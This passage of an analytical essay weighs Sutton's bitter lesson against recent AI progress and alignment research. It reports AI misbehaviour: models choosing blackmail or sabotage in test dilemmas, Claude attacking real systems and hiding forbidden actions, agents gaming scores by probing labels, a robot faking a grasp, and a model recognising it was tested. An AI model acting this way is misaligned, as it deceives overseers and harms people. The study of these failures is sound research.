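Reinforcement learning may only have made the model more reliable at things it could already do. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models trained this way did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. Researchers at Nvidia then reported that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions that the base model never found. The new proofs of 2026 also make it unlikely that today's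 models gained only reliability, since a base model would hardly ever write a long and original proof by luck.

### Who supplies the problems

R1-Zero needed no worked solutions, but it did need questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed those too. One language model both sets and solves coding problems, while a program that runs Python code checks that each problem is valid and each answer correct. Some problems require the model to predict a program's output, others to find an input that produces a given output, and others to write a program that fits some examples. The only example the model received was a program that returns its input unchanged.

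To keep the problems at a useful level of difficulty, the model's reward for setting one is 1 minus the share of its own attempts that succeed, except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. A problem it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. As the model improves, it has to set harder problems to earn the same reward. This partly addresses Silver and Sutton's expectation that a strong agent would outgrow any fixed way of generating data.

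The best version with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4% on tests of coding and mathematics. This was 1.8 points more than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 questions that people had collected and was still better at mathematics. The method helped larger models more, adding 5.7 points to a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion. It did less well with a Llama model, which averaged 19.2%, compared with 20.5% for a version trained on human-selected problems.

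Once it is running, Absolute Zero passes Javed's holiday test, because it would keep generating data without any engineers. But the data are all about short Python programs, whose behaviour a computer can check perfectly, and the model had already learned to program from people's code. Absolute Zero is a counterexample to the claim that synthetic data always depends on human experts, but it provides little evidence about drones or clients.

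Commercial training still depends heavily on people. In his summary of Sutton's position, Patel calls the usual training tasks "human furnished playgrounds". An environment for training an office agent might include a copy of an accounting program, a set of invoices and a program that checks whether the books balance. Someone who knows accounting has to help design it. Labelbox, a sponsor of Patel's interview with Sutton, advertised such environments and its network of experts. The Information reported that month that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

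A method can require human labour of this kind and still be consistent with the bitter lesson. Someone also had to write the rules of chess into AlphaZero, and Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. A check on the final accounts specifies what success is but leaves the model to find out how to achieve it. The amount of labour matters more. If every new skill needs its own expert-written environment, progress depends on how many experts a company can hire, which is what Sutton warns against. If skills carry over to new tasks, a limited number of environments could be enough. *Absolute Zero* gives some evidence that they do, since training one model only on coding problems it had generated itself raised its average mathematics score by 15.2 points.

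### What would decide the question

The best evidence for Sutton would be an agent that learned with little or no human text and overtook language models on a wide range of tasks. His case would also be stronger if language models stopped improving when developers added compute but held the amount of text and expert-written tasks fixed. If the models kept improving, they would be better described as general learners. Developers' published results can't show which would happen, because developers usually increase text, tasks and compute together.

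In Go, a self-taught network took less than a day to overtake an identical network trained on human games. The same experiment is impossible for most office work or science, because an agent that starts from nothing never earns a reward. Researchers could instead pretrain several models on different amounts of text and then give each the same large amount of reinforcement learning. If the models pretrained on less text caught up and then moved ahead as the amount of reinforcement learning increased, human knowledge would be holding the others back.

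Summarizing Sutton's case, Patel writes that a model trained only on text from before 1900 would probably not come up with relativity. This suggests another test. Researchers could build such a model, let it learn from simulated experiments and see how far it got. Success would show that a model can go well beyond the text it started from. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1900, so the model might simply be weak.

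A pretrained model would settle the question of learning in use if it spent months in a job, updated its own parameters and steadily improved at the work without losing older skills. That would remove one of Sutton's main objections without requiring developers to start over. Patel expects language models to reach general intelligence first, and to build successors that are almost certainly based on Sutton's vision. If that happens, Sutton would be right about how the most capable systems eventually learn, but wrong that starting from human knowledge was a mistake.

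## How much progress is due to scale and how much to better algorithms

AI developers improve their methods at the same time as they buy more compute, so it is rarely clear which of the two contributed more to a better model. People interpret recent progress in three ways. In the pure-scale interpretation, which matches the strong scaling hypothesis, a developer that froze its methods today would still reach far greater abilities by buying more chips, and new methods only lower the cost of training. If this is right, losses should stay on the old scaling curves, and the laboratories with the largest training runs should have the best models.

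According to the scale-plus-algorithms reading, which is closer to the weak hypothesis, compute helps only through better methods. If this is right, losses should fall faster than the old curves when researchers find improvements, and a smaller training run with new methods should be able to beat a larger one with old methods.

On the hidden-limits reading, scaling either stops improving models or leaves them without something essential. Loss might level off, or loss and test scores might keep improving while models still fail at ordinary work or need far more practice than a person to learn it.

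### Improvements that pay only at scale

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves. A new method that reaches the same loss as the old one with a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this measure to more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. Even so, they attributed 60% to 95% of the total improvement to growth in compute.

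In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out where the savings had come from. They started from an estimate, based on Ho's work, that efficiency had risen 22,000-fold over those 11 years, or about 2.5-fold a year. They then removed well-known improvements, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding position, from small language models to see how much each had saved. Together these explained less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten, bringing the total to under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

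Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained Transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that Transformers replaced, with different amounts of compute. The Transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased, so their advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to large training runs and combined with estimates from the literature, the results accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers. That total is rough because the extrapolation is long. The results for small models don't depend on the extrapolation, and they show that algorithms had improved far more slowly at that scale than the usual figures suggest.

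*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. In the example, using this design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale might reasonably drop it.

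The example also shows why nobody can divide the credit cleanly between scale and design. The shares depend on which change comes first, and either order gives a correct account. If a laboratory moves from the old design at 10²⁰ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁵, the old design would need 400,000 times its original compute to match the resulting model. If the laboratory changes the design first, the design contributes a factor of 1.1 and scale contributes about 364,000. If it scales up first, scale contributes 100,000 and the design contributes 4.

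The ambiguity is smaller over short periods. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months and that scale therefore inflates their estimates only slightly. He asks them to publish the data.

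Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that METR, an evaluation organization, estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, with a plausible range from 30% faster to three times as fast. METR thought the main cause was probably Anthropic's use of AI to automate research. But Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's own assessment of its fundamental algorithmic progress.

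### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reasoning

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Karpathy estimated that it was pretrained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and described the improvement as real but diffuse. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July.

By then OpenAI had found a better use for its compute in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which produced o1 in September 2024 and later o3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives both the pretraining losses that OpenAI has since published and scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

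| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text equally well, each with a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

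Supporters of pure scale can count this as scaling a known method, since OpenAI said that o3 had used ten times the training compute of o1. But such increases add little to total compute only while reinforcement learning is a small share of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 9%, but if it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* concluded that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining, had almost done so in xAI's Grok 4, and might therefore speed up progress only once.

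Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. OpenAI introduced o1 with a chart on which accuracy rose in a straight line as the model used more compute per question. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that the line is less impressive than it looks because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each further step in accuracy multiplies the compute needed.

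Simply repeating attempts can produce a similar line. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, ten attempts succeed about 10% of the time and a hundred succeed 63% of the time, provided that something can pick out the right answer. Ord guessed that o1 did better, but he couldn't confirm it from OpenAI's chart because the compute axis had no numbers.

Ord had a similar complaint about o3's results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the score rose from o1's 32% to 88% within months. The best version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. No o1 and o3 results used the same amount of compute, so they could not be compared directly. Ord expected algorithms to need a third as much compute each year and chips to become 1.4 times cheaper, which together would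 cut costs about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about five years, so he read the 88% as a preview of what would be affordable around 2030.

Costs fell much faster. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same test for under $12 a puzzle. It estimated that the earlier o3 result cost about $4,500 a puzzle, so the price fell nearly 400-fold in a year. Ord was right that the first result came from spending more, but cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the later fall in price. Most of the saving must have come from better training and better use of each token, at least on puzzles of this kind.

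The gains from reasoning were also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on those conditions.

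### The loss curves of 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining was still improving. Then Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the major mathematical results began at 0.76. Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply starting with GPT-5.3. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

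Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, date the change in the rate of decline, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, to February 2026. A fall of 0.15, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, takes almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Falling from 0.732 to 0.70 would take less than three months at the later rate and about a year and a half at the earlier one.

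The size of the acceleration depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) draws the simpler conclusion stated in its title. He still wants to see the losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI did not publish. Without that information, the curve can't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

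The break may be partly due to OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned and then used computing capacity that it had been unable to exploit. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. If gw is right, a rate closer to 0.04 may predict the next few years better than 0.156.

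Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they could improve on this test without improving as much on other material. Ivanov tested 19 open-weight models on web text, code and other material. Their losses across these materials were closely correlated, and his estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed loss barely changed with the test material. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI's mix of training data may have changed more than that of the open models.

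The measurements also have smaller problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. The newer tokenizer generally uses fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If a piece of code has a total loss of 90 and the number of tokens falls from 100 to 97, the loss per token rises from 0.90 to 0.93 even though the predictions are no worse. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress before 2026 and exaggerated the later break.

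On December 4, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve, which is a useful check because it comes from another company with other data. 机器之心 lists the values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

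The loss levels don't show which company is ahead, because the test material differs and Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into more pieces, which lowers the loss per token. The trend is more informative. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026, and by about 0.04 a year from then to the November internal model. Techkoll reports METR's view that this acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before it while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The evidence for Anthropic's acceleration also depends heavily on the unreleased models. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 the loss fell by only 0.013, which is hard to distinguish from the earlier trend.

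OpenAI's loss fell faster in early 2026, but broad measures of ability did not rise faster. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this ability until 2025 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, and together the two could produce a steady rise in test scores. If so, and if the one-time boost from reinforcement learning has ended, it ended just as pretraining took over.

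### The case for hidden limits

Ilya Sutskever had made the case for scale since 2014, so his change of emphasis carries some weight. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He said pretraining had been a safe way for companies to spend money because its results were predictable, but good text was running out. He accepted that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but did not believe it would transform everything.

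Sutskever's deeper concern was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and Sutskever would expect the second to have the better career. Poor generalization would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a test and then, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and later bring back the first.

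OpenAI's record supports his description of the period just before he spoke, when its pretraining loss had hardly changed since GPT-4. The steep fall began about three months later. If Brockman's account is accurate, two years of research made that fall possible, as someone who called for research would have predicted. The lower loss doesn't resolve the point about generalization, because a model can reach a lower loss and still need 10,000 hours of practice.

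Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, a model 22 times its size that had come out seven months earlier. The difference in size overstates the reduction in compute, because Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A fivefold reduction in seven months is still very fast. It is evidence against relying on size, but not evidence of a limit on what large models can do, since a developer could apply the same improvements to a larger model.

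Yann LeCun thinks that language models lack a model of the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that each of the two million optic nerve fibres carries roughly a byte a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large language model, and most of it concerns things that nobody writes down. He proposes systems that learn from video by predicting an abstract description of what comes next, leaving out details such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which he helped to build, learned from over a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new laboratories, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time.

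LeCun's forecasts about text have held up less well than his research. In January 2022 he told Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could answer questions about this. His broader argument may still hold for skills that depend on fine control or seeing, where a correct verbal answer isn't enough. Losses on text and code can't test whether it does.

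A common measure of a model's ability is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on actual use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI's model managed in the company's own work, and 41 times what Google's model managed at Google. The length also grew more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Real work has unclear goals and no automatic checker, so the gap fits Sutskever's view that test scores overstate general competence. But the length was still growing, so these data are better evidence that progress in real work is delayed than that it has reached a limit.

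### Whether compute alone could have produced the curves

Scaling laws give a rough way to test whether scale alone could explain recent progress. With the usual exponent of about 0.05, and methods held fixed, reducing the loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 takes about 30 times as much compute. If o3's training run used about as much as GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-6.2 Astra's would need 6 × 10²⁶, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. OpenAI could afford that, so scale alone could account for the steep improvement in its models, even though it looks like the result of new algorithms.

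Anthropic's figures are harder to explain that way. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less. This limit is about 320 times GPT-3's compute and less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, an older and weaker model. By the same scaling law, the fall from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.279 to Fable 5.2's 0.237 takes 26 times the compute. If Fable 5.2 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and scale alone explained the fall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than GPT-4, so algorithms must have improved greatly either before or after its release. The exponent may differ on Anthropic's test material, but a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

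According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. In the same article he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Anthropic's evidence therefore counts against the idea that the developer with the biggest training run will lead, but much less against the idea that the one with the biggest computing budget will.

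This favours the view that progress comes from both scale and better algorithms, but it makes their contributions even harder to separate. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that find better algorithms, and if METR is right about Anthropic, AI models running on that compute now do a growing share of the research. Someone who believes in pure scale could say that compute is producing the algorithms too. That argument is close to what Sutton meant by methods that discover, but it gives up the claim that known methods are enough.

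The 2026 data also count against the version of the hidden-limits reading in which pretraining had reached its end. Model loss kept falling at two companies, on different data, after several prominent researchers had expected little more from pretraining. The data don't test the version in which models lack something essential, because neither loss nor a benchmark score measures how much practice a model needs to learn a new job.

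## The bitter lesson as a guide to alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. If hand-built solutions tend to lose to methods that improve with compute, alignment researchers should presumably prefer methods that improve as models do. The essay *The Sweet Lesson* calls this inference a corollary of the bitter lesson. One of its examples is debate, in which AI assistants argue over a question before a judge. A longer debate uses more compute and should make the verdict more reliable.

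Sutton's evidence doesn't transfer easily to alignment, because researchers in the fields he cites could measure success with little effort. An alignment test can show that a model lied in one scenario, but no score predicts how the model will behave once it is more capable than the people checking it. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

The bitter lesson is also a claim about which methods work best in the long run. Statistical speech recognition took decades to get from Dragon to Whisper, and its failures along the way did little harm. A serious failure by a very capable AI system might be impossible to undo, so an alignment method that proves best only after decades of trial and error could come too late to prevent one.

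A method can also improve with compute, but too slowly to keep the number of harmful actions from rising. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the share of a model's actions that are harmful, but also leads people to give the model ten times as much work. The number of harmful actions then rises fivefold.

### Feedback instead of rules

Few researchers now try to write an AI system's values as code. A filter that blocks every question about poisons is useless to a toxicologist and still misses a dangerous request that is worded unusually. Patching the filter means adding endless exceptions, the same problem that slowed Cyc.

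In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated the main alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that fitted these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

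By this formula, if one clip scores two points higher than another, people should prefer it 88% of the time. The robot then learned by trial and error to earn high scores. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, it learned a movement that is hard to define in code.

OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2022. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

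But the method optimizes people's approval, which is only a proxy for what they want. In the 2017 project, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the problem in 2022 by letting a large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and training smaller reward models to imitate it. When a program generated n answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest, the true reward roughly followed

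d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1 when the program chooses among about 150 answers. With 10,000 answers it falls to 0.81, although the small model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models delayed the decline, which is some support for relying on scale. But in this setting, more computation eventually makes the result worse, which doesn't happen to a chess program that knows what a win is.

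### Whether a constitution is hand-built knowledge

Human feedback is also slow and expensive. In 2022 Anthropic replaced part of it with AI feedback based on written principles, a method it called Constitutional AI. A model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer against a principle from a short list, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. An AI system then compared pairs of new answers using the same principles, and Anthropic trained a reward model on those comparisons. The method can improve as models do, because a better model should compare answers more accurately without extra human work.

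People wrote the principles, however. Anthropic now trains its models with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes itself as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to be. The constitution was written by hand, as Cyc's rules were, but Cyc applied its rules literally, whereas Claude interprets the constitution using what it has learned about language and people. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value that might arise in millions of conversations, and says the company aims instead for good judgement in context.

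On this view, a constitution resembles the rules of chess in AlphaZero, which define success but not how to achieve it. The comparison overstates the similarity, because a program can check for checkmate exactly, while deciding whether an answer is honest takes judgement, which the AI judge may lack. More compute also won't correct a mistake in the constitution, and a model that interprets the constitution better may follow the mistake more faithfully.

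The text seems to affect what models learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of their values, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the specification.

### Reasons and cases

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment training has to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of achieving this at Anthropic. Its main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail dilemma, the model works as a company's agent and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair.

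Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
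| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data is very unlike the test, because a person faces the dilemma and the model only talks to them, without tools. Yet training on it matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test improved the test scores but not the separate audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such cases, had a near-zero blackmail rate but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

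The quality of the reasoning mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and when Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, harmful choices rose to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Smaller experiments suggested that such gains last through later reinforcement learning.

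These results partly support the bitter lesson. A model that learns general principles does better than one corrected case by case, which resembles writing rules by hand. But the choice of data also mattered, since three million well-chosen tokens did as well as 85 million of another kind. People also chose the dilemmas, wrote the constitution and designed the rewriting step.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), the head of a different Anthropic team, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* on every production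 model since Claude Opus 4.5, so these methods probably reduce misbehaviour without preventing it.

The two accounts are compatible if situations can differ from training by degrees. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognize forks. Most evaluations of AI are mild tests, like showing the network a new fork of a similar design from a familiar angle. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from the training pictures. The essay likens the step from a chatbot to an AI that runs the world to this harder test. Advice to users and a blackmail scenario differ greatly in form, but both are written dilemmas in which the right answer is fairly clear.

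### Weak supervisors and strong students

Human feedback works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalization project (2023) simulated the situation in which people can no longer do this. A weak model took the place of the human supervisor, and a much stronger model was trained on its flawed labels. GPT-4 trained on GPT-2's labels did far better than GPT-2 on many language tasks, and came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. It recovered much less of its ability at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to actual alignment training.

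A student model can outdo its teacher because it already understands the task from pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate what to do. This works best if the teacher's errors are random, because the student can't predict them and learns the underlying pattern instead. If a teacher always prefers confident answers, the student can learn that preference too, and training on more labels will only make it copy the preference more exactly.

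Debate gives the weaker judge more help. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of language models argue about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as the inference from the bitter lesson would predict. But when DeepMind researchers tested debate on tasks in which the debaters had no hidden text to quote, the results were mixed.

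A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how the success rate of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo scores to rate models in four games between an overseer and a stronger system. At a gap of 400 points, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debate but less than 14% in each of the other three games, which included spotting a deliberate flaw in code. Success rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger. Supervision can therefore improve with compute and still fail if the supervised system improves faster.

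### Automated alignment researchers

Another way to use growing compute is to have AI do the alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the weak-to-strong problem in 2026. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

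If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student with correct labels 80%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task of choosing the better of two chat replies, and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. Detailed workflows written by people made the agents perform worse, as Sutton would have expected, but assigning each agent a different broad direction helped.

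The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring without limit, so some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On coding problems, they ran the code instead of learning from the weak teacher. The best method carried over to new mathematics and coding data. But when Wen and colleagues tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

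*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger project in which the agents tried to fix ten alignment failures that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on several tests, which rewards methods that improve everything. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap to a perfect score would get 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 82% for deception, but only 26% for flattery. They also helped on a test that the agents had never seen. When the agents optimized a single test, the improvement did not generalize, much as *Teaching Claude Why* found.

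Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for the same problems, and the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

Claude Sonnet 5 then trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The comparison favors Claude Sonnet 5 because it was optimizing that audit score directly.

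Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They limit their claims to failures that can already be measured, and cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers are dangerous on problems where human judges would miss their mistakes. Automation therefore speeds up the part of alignment research that most resembles Sutton's cases, but someone still has to devise tests for failures that nobody has seen yet.

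### Reading networks by hand

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a network. Sutton's remark that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex was part of his advice about building minds. It could also count against interpretability, because people who can't write those contents down may not be able to read them either. But an investigator may need to understand only one part of a network, such as whatever represents an intention to deceive.

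For several years researchers favoured the sparse autoencoder. While a network processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild that list from a few active items in a very large dictionary, and they hope that each item stands for one idea, such as "flattery" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". The method uses learning, but it also assumes something about how networks organize their contents. A linear probe is much simpler. It learns one weighted sum of the numbers that separates labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

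Two comparisons in early 2025 favoured simple probes over sparse autoencoders. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested both on 113 datasets and found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage, even in conditions where they ought to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two approaches at detecting harmful requests. Simple probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, where probes that used a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse. These comparisons are less fair to sparse autoencoders as a means of discovery, since a probe can find only what its user already knows to look for.

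The DeepMind team then gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on concrete tasks. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers adjusted the model's internal state to suppress this recognition and checked whether it then behaved worse. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stresses that simple adjustments worked better than complex methods.

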